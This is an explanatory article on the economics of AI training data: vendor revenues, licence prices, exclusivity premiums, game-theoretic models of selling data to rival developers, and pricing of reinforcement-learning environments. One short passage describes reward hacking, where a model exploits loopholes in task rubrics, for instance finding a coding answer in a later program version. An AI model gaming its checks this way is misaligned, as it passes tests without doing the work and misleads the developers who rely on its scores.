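# How one firm's purchase of training data affects its rivals: prices, exclusivity and data sharing among AI developers

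## What training data is, who sells it, and how one purchase affects other firms

Training data is the material an AI model learns from, including text, images, recordings, worked examples, graded answers and practice tasks. Developers, the firms that train the models, took most of their early data from the open web without paying for it. They now spend billions of dollars a year with vendors, the firms that make, collect or license out the data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete for many of the same users and share at least one vendor. A purchase by one of them can therefore affect another's costs, model quality or market position, even though the other firm was not part of the deal.

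### What developers pay for

Developers train a large language model in stages and buy something different for each. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, compares pre-training, in which the model processes enormous quantities of web pages, books and code, to reading through a whole library. It compares mid-training to working through selected textbooks, and post-training to instruction on the job, in which the model imitates expert demonstrations, or attempts tasks and adjusts according to its scores.

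For the library stage, developers license existing text, images, music and video from their owners. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists such deals from 2020 to 2025. Some are priced per item. HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 a title, with half going to the author, while independent musicians' tracks were licensed for €0.30 to €2 each and video for $1 to $4 a minute. The large deals grant access to an entire archive or feed for a fixed fee. Google pays the forum site Reddit $60 million a year, and OpenAI agreed to pay the newspaper group News Corp more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's own services. Most of these licences are non-exclusive, so the owner can sell the same access to other developers. The figures come from announcements, company filings and press reports. Most deals never become public, so the list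 probably overrepresents large deals and those that companies wanted to publicise.

Developers pay people to produce data for post-training. A lawyer might draft an ideal answer to a question about a lease, grade an AI model's answers, or write a rubric, a scoring guide that lists what a good answer must contain. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing rubrics to designing the bar exam. Prices vary widely. Huxiu reports 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (very roughly $150 to $440) for a single record of real user behaviour in China, and around 10,000 yuan for a record of complicated work across several software tools.

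Reinforcement-learning environments are the newest of these products. An environment is simulated software in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores each attempt. One might be a copy of Airbnb's website, with the task of finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates. Another might be a copy of Excel with hundreds of tasks. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment startups and developers for the research group Epoch AI. They heard prices of $200 to $2,000 a task, and about $300,000 for a faithful replica of a product as complex as the messaging program Slack.

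Vendors either produce the last two kinds of data to one customer's order (custom data) or produce them once and sell them to several developers (off-the-shelf data). The catalogue on Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* page has more than 50,000 ready tasks, which the company advertises as "the same datasets used by the world's top AI labs". This sales pitch names no buyers, but it shows that a vendor sees shared data as a selling point.

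### Who sells it, and how much they earn

The sellers of licensed material are mostly publishers and platforms whose main business is not AI. The people who wrote or posted the material are seldom paid. In 17 of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, the buyer paid only the intermediary. Expert work comes from specialist vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, Handshake and Scale AI. Most of them used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now sell environments too, as do many startups that specialise in them. Developers also build some environments themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing".

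Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with younger developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Most of its revenue therefore comes from firms that largely compete with one another.

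Mercor's revenue figure is gross, and the company passes about two thirds of it on to the contractors who do the work, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting. That would leave it roughly $200 million for the half-year. Its June revenue, multiplied by twelve, came to $2 billion. In November investors valued the company at $20 billion, as its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

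Other vendors have grown at a similar pace. The Information puts Handshake's annualised gross revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January 2026. Surge AI had already passed $1 billion a year by mid-2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Slator, a language-industry research firm, estimates in its March 2026 *Data-for-AI Report* that outside spending on datasets, managed services, platforms and licences comes to $9.3 billion for the year. Mercor and Handshake now have combined annualised revenue of about $3 billion, a third of that total, so either a few vendors hold much of the market or the March estimate is already too low, and quite possibly both are true. The Chinese market is much smaller. Huxiu puts budgets for advanced data there at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or some $300 million.

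These sums are small for the customers, though large for a young industry. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI alone will spend around $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, about twice Slator's figure for the whole data market.

### Why data is an unusual thing to buy

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use leaves all of it for others. A novel is non-rival as training data because a hundred developers can each train on the whole text, whereas a barrel of oil can be burned only once. A good is excludable if its owner can keep out people who do not pay. A newspaper can be excludable because its publisher can put it behind a paywall, but the owner of a street lamp cannot stop people who haven't paid from using its light.

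Data is non-rival and only partly excludable, because anyone with a copy can make another. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Markets*, attribute much of the odd behaviour of these markets to the near-zero cost of replication. Easy copying also makes data hard to display, because a buyer cannot judge a dataset without looking at it, but a buyer who has seen all of it no longer needs to pay. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. Vendors address it by offering samples.

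Data is non-rival in use, but its value to one firm can depend on who else has it. If two developers train on the same set of tax-return tasks, each still has all of the data, but neither can advertise the only model that is good at tax returns. Zhang et al. describe this as an externality between users of the same data, which can be positive between colleagues who work on one product and negative between competitors.

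An externality is a gain or loss that falls on someone outside a transaction, such as the harm factory smoke does to neighbours. A buyer externality is a gain or loss that one developer's data purchase causes another developer and that the price does not reflect. Suppose one developer buys the tax-return tasks, and accountants drop a competing model in favour of that developer's model. The competitor loses customers, but neither the vendor nor the buyer had any reason to count that loss when they agreed on a price.

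In writing about privacy, "data externality" means that one person's data reveals facts about another. A woman who sends her DNA to a genealogy site, for example, discloses a good deal about her brother, who never consented. The harm is an individual's exposure, and the usual remedies are consent rules and privacy law. A buyer externality instead helps or harms a firm, and it can arise from data with no personal information, such as invented spreadsheet exercises. In both cases, though, one acquisition of data can change the value of another. Once the site has the sister's DNA, the brother's is worth less to it because it can infer much of what his would add.

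The same thing happens with training data. Diminishing returns means that each further helping of similar data adds less than the one before: the ten-thousandth spreadsheet exercise teaches a model less than the hundredth did. Overlap is the degree to which two datasets teach the same things, as two newspapers do when they print the same agency reports. Write v(A) for what dataset A is worth to a developer that holds no other, and v(A and B) for the worth of the two together. The datasets overlap when

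v(A and B) − v(A) < v(B),

that is, when B adds less to a developer that already has A than it would on its own. The inequality can also run the other way, since some datasets are worth more in combination. Overlap determines how much a purchase can disturb anybody else. A developer that buys what its model has already learned from other sources barely improves, and its rivals will hardly notice.

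### Five channels from one purchase to other firms

Developers compete for users in the downstream market. When one developer buys a dataset, the purchase can affect a rival in five ways.

| Channel | Effect on the first buyer | Effect on the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Relative quality: the buyer's model improves, so the rival's is worse by comparison | Gain | Loss |
| 2. Cost spreading: the vendor recovers its production cost from more buyers | Gain if its own price reflects later sales; otherwise none | Gain, if the vendor lowers the price |
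| 3. Vendor learning: the vendor does better work for its next customer | Gain on later orders, loss of some of its lead | Gain |
| 4. Leakage: data, specifications or methods reach another customer | Loss | Gain |
| 5. Distillation: the rival trains on the improved model's outputs | Loss | Gain |

Only relative quality hurts the rival. The other four channels help it, at least if it can buy from the same vendor or query the buyer's model. The net effect depends on the size of each, so nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether a developer should mind its competitor's data purchases.

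When one developer buys training data that improves its model, the relative quality of rival models falls, and some users leave them even though they are exactly as good as before. Rivals lose many users if people switch easily and want the same thing from both products, and almost none if the developers serve different customers. This is also why a developer may want an exclusive licence, which bars the vendor from selling the data to anyone else, and may pay several times the ordinary price for it.

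Because data is non-rival, several buyers can share the cost of producing it. If a dataset costs F to make and nothing to copy, n buyers can cover its cost at F/n each, so tasks that cost $600,000 to produce could go to three developers for $200,000 apiece. The vendor need not pass the saving on. If a dataset costs $67 to make and sells for $100, the vendor earns a gross margin of 33%, about the same as Mercor's recent one. A second sale at the same price would raise the margin over the two sales to roughly 66%, and the vendor might well prefer that to a discount. Competition between vendors pushes prices down, sometimes too far. Zhang and colleagues point out that it tends to drive the price of data towards the cost of a copy, at which point the seller cannot recover what it spent on the original. Such a low price benefits later buyers of existing data but discourages vendors from making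 new datasets.

A lower price for training data probably matters little to a rival that is a big developer. Barber and Denain quote an estimate by Mechanize, a startup that makes training environments, that compute costs about $2,400 per task during reinforcement learning, more than most tasks cost to buy. A developer that got its tasks free would still pay the larger part of the total cost. The saving should matter more to small developers, for which the price of data may decide whether they train on it at all.

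The main testimony on vendor learning comes from a vendor, Mercor. Foody writes of its two groups of customers, developers and ordinary enterprises, that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other". He is not describing two rival developers, but he credits the effect to an expert network, evaluation methods and training infrastructure that both groups share. OpenAI and Anthropic, both Mercor customers, presumably draw on much the same things. If so, the developer that first orders a difficult kind of task bears the vendor's early mistakes, and a developer that orders it six months later gets a more experienced supplier. The first buyer also benefits on its next order. Foody offers no measurements, and he was announcing a funding round at the time.

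Leakage differs from vendor learning in that it spreads a customer's secrets rather than skill. Anyone who sees an order for 5,000 tasks about insurance claims can infer where the developer thinks its model is weak and what it plans to sell next. Barber and Denain list keeping training priorities confidential among the reasons developers build environments in-house, and SiliconANGLE reported the same worry among Scale AI's customers after Meta bought a stake in that company. Skill and secrets are hard to separate in practice, because a project manager who has learned from one developer how to write rubrics that a model cannot cheat will still know how on the next contract. Theft by outsiders is a separate problem, since it harms the customer without necessarily helping any competitor.

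Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, lets a rival learn from a dataset without dealing with the vendor. If a firm buys expert answers on contract law and trains its model on them, a rival can send that model thousands of questions on the subject and train its own model on the replies. The replies contain less than the original dataset, and the rival has to pay for the queries and may have to evade the buyer's terms of use. An exclusive licence does not prevent this, because it binds the vendor and not the users of the finished model. The vendor loses as well, since a rival that can learn enough from the replies has less reason to buy the data.

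## One dataset, two competing buyers: sell to one or to both?

A vendor can copy a finished dataset at no cost, but selling it to two competing developers isn't always more profitable than selling it to one, because a developer will pay extra if its rival goes without. Four numbers are enough to work out when that extra payment exceeds what a second customer would pay.

### The rule

Red and Green are two competing developers. If neither has the data, each earns N from its users. If only one has it, that developer earns W and the other earns L. If both have it, each earns B. The table shows these earnings, in millions of dollars, for two invented cases. In the mild case few users switch between models, and in the fierce case many do.

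| | Mild rivalry | Fierce rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| N: each developer, if neither has the data | 10 | 10 |
| W: the only holder | 17 | 17 |
| L: the developer without it | 6 | 4 |
| B: each developer, if both have it | 12 | 9 |
| Price of an exclusive licence, W − L | 11 | 13 |
| Price of one ordinary licence, B − L | 6 | 5 |
| Revenue from two ordinary licences, 2(B − L) | 12 | 10 |

Suppose the vendor offers Red an exclusive licence, and Red knows that Green will get the data if Red refuses. Red then gets W if it buys and L if it refuses, so it will pay up to W − L, which is 11 in the mild case and 13 in the fierce one. N is irrelevant because one of the two developers gets the data either way. If the vendor instead offers both developers an ordinary licence, each expects the other to buy. Each then gets B if it buys and L if it refuses, so each will pay up to B − L.

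The vendor earns more from exclusivity when W − L is greater than 2(B − L). Adding 2L to both sides gives the rule:

W + L > 2B.

In the mild case, W + L is 23 and 2B is 24, so the vendor sells to both firms and collects 12, rather than the 11 it would get from selling to one. In the fierce case, W + L is 21 and 2B is 18, so it sells to one firm and collects 13, rather than the 10 it would get from selling to both.

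The left side of the inequality is what the two developers earn in total, before paying for the data, when only one of them has it. The right side is the same total when both have it. The vendor does best by choosing the option with the larger total. In the fierce case, selling a second copy raises Green's earnings from 4 to 9 but lowers Red's from 17 to 9, so the total falls by 3. In the mild case, it raises Green's earnings by 6 and lowers Red's by only 5, so the total rises by 1.

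The exclusivity premium, the exclusive price divided by the ordinary one, is about 1.8 in the mild case and 2.6 in the fierce one. With two possible buyers, a vendor earns more by selling exclusively only if the premium exceeds 2. With five, the premium would have to exceed 5. Some developers pay several times the ordinary price for exclusive environments, but that alone does not prove that the vendor earned more than it would have by selling to every interested developer.

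### Both developers can end up worse off

In the fierce case, Red pays 13 of its 17 and keeps 4, while Green pays nothing and earns 4. In the mild case, each developer pays 6 of its 12 and keeps 6. If the vendor had never offered the data, each would have earned 10.

Most of the vendor's income comes out of what the developers were already earning. In the mild case the data raises the developers' combined earnings from 20 to 24, and the vendor collects 12. In the fierce case it raises them from 20 to 21, and the vendor collects 13. In both cases, a dataset that cost 9 to produce would be profitable for the vendor but would leave the three firms together worse off than if nobody had made it. These figures leave out users, who get at least one better model and might gain more than the firms lose.

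In the fierce case, B is also lower than N. If the vendor gave the data to both developers for free, each would earn 9 instead of 10, because their improvements would cancel out and something else, perhaps a price war, would lower profits. Each would still accept the data, because a developer that refused alone would earn 4.

### If the vendor cannot turn to the rival

The exclusive price depends on what Red thinks will happen if it refuses. If nobody would get the data, perhaps because Green won't buy from this vendor, Red gets N by refusing, so it will pay at most W − N, which is 7 in both cases. That leaves Red with 10, the same as if the data had never existed, and only Green is worse off.

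Ordinary licences hold their price better. At 5 each in the fierce case, Red does no worse by buying if Green buys too, and does better by buying if Green doesn't (17 − 5 = 12, against 10), so the vendor doesn't have to threaten anyone. If the vendor can reach both developers but has no fallback buyer for an exclusive licence, it can earn 7 from an exclusive licence, or 10 in the fierce case and 12 in the mild one from two ordinary licences, so it sells to both. The ordinary price falls only if one refusal would cancel the whole project, as when a vendor will make a dataset for two customers or not at all. Each developer will then pay at most B − N, which is 2 in the mild case and negative in the fierce one, so the exclusive licence at 7 again earns more.

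The threat is often credible in practice, because once Red has refused, the vendor still profits by selling to Green. Open bidding between the two would lead to the same price, since each would bid up to W − L to avoid being the one without the data.

The vendor has a reason to break its promise of exclusivity. After Red has paid 13, the vendor can earn up to 5 more by secretly selling Green a copy, which would leave Red with 9 − 13, a loss of 4. If Red expects this, it won't pay more than 5 for a licence that is exclusive in name only. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) studies one seller dealing with many buyers who affect each other, and finds that public and private contracts lead to inefficient outcomes for different reasons. When everyone can see the contracts, the distortion comes from their effect on what a buyer gets by refusing, whereas when offers are private, it comes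 from the harm or benefit that buyers would do to one another at the efficient outcome. An exclusive data licence is worth its full price only if the buyer can detect a second sale, which is difficult because copies of a dataset are hard to trace.

### Paying to keep a good from others

The idea that a buyer will pay more for a good if it fears the other buyer getting it comes from Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996). *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* starts from the example of Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that other countries would get them. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling. Russia is thought to have cancelled around $900 million of Ukraine's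 debts.

Their model has one indivisible good and any number of buyers. Each buyer has a valuation, which is what it would gain by owning the good, and each suffers a loss that depends on which other buyer gets it. The seller announces a procedure in advance and sticks to it. In the best procedure the seller tells each buyer that, if it alone stays out, the good will go to the buyer whose ownership would hurt it most. The seller then earns

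the sum of every buyer's worst fear + the largest surplus from a sale, if there is one,

where the surplus from a sale is the winner's valuation minus the losses of everyone else.

In the fierce case of the Red and Green example, the valuation is W − N = 7 and the fear is N − L = 6. The formula gives 6 + 6 + 1 = 13, which is the price of the exclusive licence, and the winner pays all of it. If L falls to 2, the fear becomes 8 and exceeds the valuation. An exclusive sale would then bring in 15, and two ordinary licences (with B still at 9) would bring in 14. But the vendor can collect 8 from each developer, 16 in all, by promising to sell to nobody. This resembles Ukraine's position. When a sale would harm the other buyers more than it would benefit the winner, the seller earns most by keeping the good and charging every buyer for not selling it.

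The result still holds, though less neatly, when buyers know things the seller doesn't. In one of the paper's examples there are two buyers, and each one's valuation and the harm it would do to the other are random numbers between 0 and 1. The harm leads the seller to raise its minimum price from ½ to ¾, so it sells less often. A buyer whose valuation is below ¾ has no chance of getting the good but still pays ⅜. If it stayed out, the other buyer would certainly get the good, and the first would expect to lose ½. Paying the fee reduces that expected loss by ⅜, to ⅛.

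Red and Green would both prefer to boycott the seller, since each would keep 10 if neither bought the data. But either one would then gain by buying it for anything under 7. Jehiel and colleagues show that a boycott always fails in this way when the buyers can't pay one another to stay out. If they can, it may hold, although competition authorities would scrutinize two developers that made such payments.

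The most important assumption is that the seller keeps its word about where the good goes after a refusal and about never selling it later. Ukraine could prove it would never sell its weapons by destroying them. A data vendor can delete a dataset but can hardly prove that no copy survives, and it can always hire the same experts to write another one. A payment to keep training data off the market therefore looks much less likely than a payment for exclusive use. The 1996 model also covers only a good that one buyer can own. Data is non-rival, so the vendor can sell to both buyers, which is its best option in the mild case.

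### Selling to all, to some, or selling something worse

Jehiel and colleagues take the harm buyers do to each other as given, while *Information Sale and Competition* (Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2019) derives it from how the buyers compete. In its model, a vendor like Nielsen or Bloomberg has a demand forecast that it can sell to many competing firms. The vendor can exclude some of them, and it can add random noise to the forecast before selling it.

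The vendor's best choice depends on whether the buyers' decisions are strategic complements or strategic substitutes. Decisions are complements if a firm wants to do more when its competitors do more. Hotel prices in one town are an example, since each hotel can charge more when the others do. Decisions are substitutes if a firm wants to do less when its competitors do more. For example, if every other salmon farm is expanding, a farmer has reason to cut back because the price of salmon is about to fall.

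When decisions are complements, the forecast is worth more to each hotel if the other hotels have it too, since each wants to move with the others. Every additional sale raises what existing buyers will pay, so the vendor sells its most accurate forecast to everybody. When decisions are substitutes, a forecast of strong demand helps a farmer produce the right amount, but if all the farmers have read it, they all expand at once and the price drops. Every additional sale therefore lowers what the other buyers will pay. If competition is intense enough, this loss outweighs the revenue from the extra customer, and the vendor earns more by excluding some firms, degrading the forecast, or both.

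Bimpikis and colleagues measure how firms' actions affect one another with one number, β, which is positive for complements, negative for substitutes and zero when firms ignore one another. The vendor starts to limit how many firms can buy its forecast, or to make the forecast less precise, when β falls below −(1 + κz/κx), where κz is the precision of the vendor's forecast and κx is the precision of what each firm already knows. If the vendor's forecast is twice as precise as the firms' own, the threshold is −3. At β = −5, the vendor earns the same whether it sells the full forecast to 60% of the firms or sells all of them a forecast one third as precise. A vendor that knows much more than its customers has a lower threshold, so it is more likely to sell the full forecast to everyone.

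Restriction can raise the vendor's profit by a large percentage, but from a small base. Compared with selling the undistorted forecast to all, the best strategy raises profit by about 7% at β = −5 and by 120% at β = −20. But at β = −20, competition has already reduced the vendor's profit to under 4% of what it would earn from firms that didn't compete.

So this vendor earns less when competition in quantities is fierce, whereas the vendor of the exclusive licence earned more. The two results are compatible. In the Red and Green example, the price of an ordinary licence also falls as rivalry becomes fiercer, from 6 to 5, and only the exclusive price rises. The vendor in the 2019 paper sells something close to ordinary licences. It makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to many firms, and one firm's refusal doesn't change what the others receive, so the vendor can't charge more by threatening to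 strengthen a firm's rivals if that firm refuses.

Studies of other kinds of competition also find that vendors limit the information they sell. *Selling information to competitive firms* (Kastl, Pagnozzi and Piccolo, 2018) finds that a monopoly provider may sell imprecise information even when more precision would cost it nothing. *Selling Strategic Information in Digital Competitive Markets* (Bounie, Dubus and Waelbroeck, 2018) considers a broker whose data lets two rival shops charge different customers different prices. The broker earns most by selling both shops equivalent data that identifies only the customers who would pay most. Withholding data on the other customers softens competition between the shops, so rivalry between buyers does not always lead to an exclusive deal.

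Bimpikis and colleagues then let each firm observe its competitors' actions imprecisely and infer part of what they bought. They call this information leakage, although the information does not pass through the vendor. The nearest equivalent among AI developers is distillation. This free-riding lowers the vendor's profit whether decisions are complements or substitutes. In one simulation with mild complements, heavy leakage leaves the vendor with 5% of the profit it would otherwise earn. With substitutes, leakage also makes the vendor degrade its forecast sooner. At β = −2, a vendor that would normally sell its full forecast sells one that is 8% as precise. With complements, the vendor never degrades the forecast, however much leaks.

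### When buyers can ignore the seller

A vendor of information can also tell different buyers different things, which is subtler than leaving a buyer out. Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues (2022), in *Selling Information in Competitive Environments*, work out how far a vendor can take this. Their leading example is a shopping platform that knows which of two products a visitor wants. Several merchants each choose one product to show, and the platform sells each of them a recommendation.

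With two merchants, a merchant's payoff is its profit margin v multiplied by

(1 if it shows the right product) − (α if its competitor does).

The number α measures how strongly the two merchants compete. If both show the right product, each gets 1 − α times its margin. At α = 1 the merchants only take sales from each other, and above 1 both would be better off if neither knew what the visitor wanted. Each merchant knows its own margin but the platform does not, so the platform has to offer a menu of recommendations and prices that leads merchants with different margins to choose different options.

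Suppose one merchant has a margin of 3 and another has a margin of 1. Informing the second merchant raises its profit by 1 and lowers the first merchant's by 3α. If α is ¼, the loss is 0.75, so it makes sense to inform both. If α is ⅔, the loss is 2, so it makes sense to inform only the first. Competition favours exclusive sale in the paper because the harm from informing the weaker buyer grows with α while the benefit stays the same. A platform that maximises revenue makes the same comparison using reduced margins, because it has to leave high-margin merchants enough profit that they don't pose as low-margin ones.

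In this paper, exclusivity comes from differences between the buyers. Red and Green are identical, and exclusivity arises in their example because the data is worth less to a developer whose rival has it (5 in the fierce case) than to one whose rival doesn't (7). If both merchants in the paper have a margin of 1, the payoffs translate to W = 1, L = −α, B = 1 − α and N = 0. W + L is then halfway between 2B and 2N, so exclusivity is never the best of the three options. The platform should inform both merchants when α is below 1 and neither when it is above 1.

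Exclusive advice here means that the other merchant gets the wrong recommendation, but merchants don't have to follow recommendations. If visitors want the two products equally often, a merchant that guesses will be right half the time, so it will follow the platform's advice only if the advice is right at least that often. If three quarters of visitors want the same product, the advice must be right at least three quarters of the time. Bonatti and colleagues call this the obedience constraint. It limits exclusivity because the platform has to give every merchant, including the ones it would like to mislead, enough correct recommendations to make its advice worth following.

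The platform fills its quota of correct advice when the competitor's margin is low, because that does the least damage. In the paper's example, margins average 1. If visitors are evenly split, a merchant gets correct advice whenever its competitor's margin is below about 0.7. With a three-quarters split, the cut-off rises to about 1.4, because merchants can guess better on their own, and this leaves the platform less room for exclusive deals. The constraint gives buyers some protection, because a monopolist seller has to give correct advice more often than it wants to. Bonatti and colleagues find that the constraint binds more tightly as competition becomes fiercer.

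Refusing to deal still hurts a merchant, because the platform's best response is to give all its competitors perfect advice. Some merchants therefore pay for advice that is no better than their own guess, because paying also limits what their competitors learn. As in the 1996 paper, stronger competition raises the seller's revenue and lowers the buyers' combined welfare.

### From market information to training data

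Two results carry over fairly directly to AI developers. The most a developer will pay depends on what its rival gets if the developer declines, and fiercer rivalry raises the price of an exclusive sale but lowers the price of a non-exclusive one. *Buying and selling information under competition*, a study of information markets with several sellers, also finds that a buyer gains more from information when its competitor knows less, which suggests an advantage in buying first.

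The distinction between strategic complements and substitutes has to be adapted for training data. A demand forecast does harm when it sends all the farmers in the same direction at once. A set of tax-return tasks can't do this kind of harm, because it makes a developer's model better at tax returns without telling the developer anything about demand. The remaining question is whether the data is worth more or less to a developer once its rival has it, that is, whether B − L is larger or smaller than W − N. For Red and Green it is smaller, which leaves room for exclusivity.

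It could easily be larger. Suppose that every leading model except Red's can work reliably in spreadsheets, and that large companies won't consider a model that can't. Spreadsheet tasks are then worth more to Red than they were when no model had the skill. This means W + L is less than B + N, so an exclusive sale can't be the vendor's best option. Data that lets developers keep up will therefore probably be sold to all of them, and exclusive deals will probably be concentrated on data that gives one developer a lead. Most licences for text archives are non-exclusive, which is consistent with this prediction, but equally consistent with owners having five or six possible customers and seeing no reason to sell to only one.

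Two buyers harm each other less when the data they buy doesn't overlap. *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (2023) describes two firms in one consumer industry that buy data about customers. If they buy the same data, they compete for the same people and reduce each other's profit. Developers that serve different customers also avoid this competition.

The vendor of training data has less control over its product than the platform does. It can't recommend an action, and selling examples it knows are wrong would ruin its reputation as soon as a customer evaluated them. It could sell one developer a smaller or older version, but the buyer decides how to use the data. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) studies a vendor whose buyer has this freedom, with a single buyer and no rivals. In its example, the possible buyers are AI providers with safety classifiers, programs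 that flag harmful text. One classifier wrongly flags 20 of every 100 safe answers and misses 40 of every 100 harmful ones. The vendor has designed a cheaper, partial dataset for a provider with slightly different errors. This dataset corrects every missed harmful answer but only 55% of the false alarms.

This dataset would bring the first provider to 95.5% accuracy if used as the vendor intends. But the provider can first reset its own classifier to let everything through. It then makes only the kind of error that the dataset corrects completely, so it reaches 100% with the cheaper product. The vendor can no longer use different versions to tell customers apart, so in the example it sells one complete dataset at one price instead of three versions at three prices. Huang and colleagues prove that this is the best strategy under a fairly standard condition on the mix of buyers. Their result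 doesn't settle what happens between competitors, but it suggests that degrading the product, which is central to the demand-forecast model, works less well for training data. The vendor would more often have to choose between selling the complete dataset and selling nothing.

The single-vendor assumption fits training data worst, because developers can choose among several vendors. In the fierce case, if Green can order an equivalent dataset elsewhere for 3, it will, because having the data is worth 5 to it. Red's exclusive licence then excludes no one, and Red earns 9 instead of 17. Red would foresee this and never pay more than 3 for the licence. If the equivalent costs Green 6, Green won't order it, and Red's licence is worth the full 13 again. An exclusive licence for training data is therefore worth more the harder the data is to reproduce, and a licence on a few thousand routine spreadsheet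 tasks should fetch little more than the tasks cost to make.

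## Practice environments for AI agents and the price of keeping them from rivals

Vendors of reinforcement-learning environments can sell each product to one developer or to several. Two vendors say that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. This is probably the best public figure for what a developer will pay to keep training data from its rivals, though there is little evidence behind it.

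### An environment built by lawyers

Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, says a practice task needs four things: a world to work in, tools for acting on it, an intent (something somebody wants done) and a grader that scores the result. In a mid-2026 talk, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, described how his company built one for legal work (transcript in Sequoia Capital, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*).

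Lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins wrote a scenario based on a project they had worked on. They then outlined the data room (the emails, messages and files that people on such a project would have), down to the file sizes. AI models helped fill in the documents, and Mercor loaded everything into a copy of Google Workspace. In one task, the model must use the data room to compare the maximum liability of an oil-tanker company with that of an energy company under a petroleum statute.

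A lawyer also writes the rubric. To test it, Mercor has a model attempt the task ten times, scores each attempt, and has reviewers and checking software look for scores that seem wrong. A developer that buys the task might have its own model attempt it a hundred times. If the rubric has a loophole, the model learns to use it, which is called reward hacking. In coding tasks, for example, a model may find the answer in a later version of the same program. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality.

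A task's difficulty also matters, because a model learns by comparing its better attempts with its worse ones, and it can't do that if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several interviewees wanted a model to pass at least 2% to 3% of the time, and one said that a developer might discard a task once the pass rate reached about 70%.

Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, on 1,800 tasks from the set that includes the legal example, using about $500,000 of compute. The model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%.

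### What developers pay

Barber and Denain gathered their prices in early 2026 from nine calls and nine written replies. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an industry analysis from January, adds a price for simple copies of websites. Foody gave Mercor's price range.

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
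| Faithful copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task, usual range | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One very complex software task (rare) | $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task, Mercor's full range | $50 to $10,000 | Sequoia Capital |
| A contract, per quarter | Often six or seven figures | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive deal | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain |

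Foody said Mercor prices a task by adding a margin to the cost of expert labor. A task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs $1,500, and the margin depends on how unusual the task is. Mercor also works backwards from what the improvement is worth to the customer.

Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, according to a September 2025 press report that Barber and Denain cite. Foody said that some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, a price he used as an example, one such customer would spend $100 million a month, about 60% of Mercor's June revenue. Mercor has several large customers, so most of those tasks presumably cost much less.

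There is much less evidence for the price of exclusivity than for the task prices. Several people, including a buyer, gave Barber and Denain the usual range for a task, but only two founders said that exclusivity costs four to five times as much. Their independent agreement is some evidence, but both sell environments and so have reason to want buyers to think exclusivity expensive. Neither showed a contract. It is also unclear whether they were comparing identical tasks, because developers may ask for exclusivity mostly on harder, custom-made tasks, which would cost more anyway. Invisible Technologies' *Why frontier labs outsource RL environments*, a vendor's blog post, repeats the multiple as a selling point and adds no evidence for it.

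### When exclusivity pays

A vendor with 1,000 tasks that sell for $500 each without exclusivity earns $500,000 from one ordinary licence, about the size of contract that a researcher at one of the newer developers described to Barber and Denain. If exclusivity does raise the price four to five times, an exclusive licence sells for $2.0 million to $2.5 million. The vendor gains from exclusivity only if it expects fewer than four or five ordinary buyers.

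Many vendors can't expect that many. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 environment companies, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and between one and three customers. For them an exclusive deal at four times the price is clearly better. Mercor can reach many more developers and has more to gain by selling the same tasks repeatedly. (Some of the small companies may have few customers because they sold exclusively, so the comparison is a little circular.)

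The premium may reflect the value of a lead over rivals, which the previous section measured with the four earnings figures W, L, B and N. The fierce case in that section gave a premium of 2.6, so a premium of four or five would mean that developers lose even more when a rival has the same data. Alternatively, a vendor with four or five likely customers may be asking for the revenue it would give up by selling to only one. That number of customers is consistent with *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup*, by the blogger andersonbcdefg, which imagines a founder selling each environment to five developers. If the second explanation is right, the premium mainly reflects how many customers vendors hope for and is weak evidence of how much developers worry about rivals.

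The break-even point moves once each sale has a cost of its own. Developers run different training software, and Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic makes its vendors use particular sandbox frameworks (the software that isolates each practice run) in most domains. Some developers have their own environments and want only tasks, rubrics and scoring functions in a matching format, according to seanzcai, in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, a newsletter post addressed to data vendors. If m is the premium and a is the cost of adapting the data for one buyer, as a share of the ordinary price, exclusivity pays when the number of ordinary buyers is below

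(m − a) / (1 − a).

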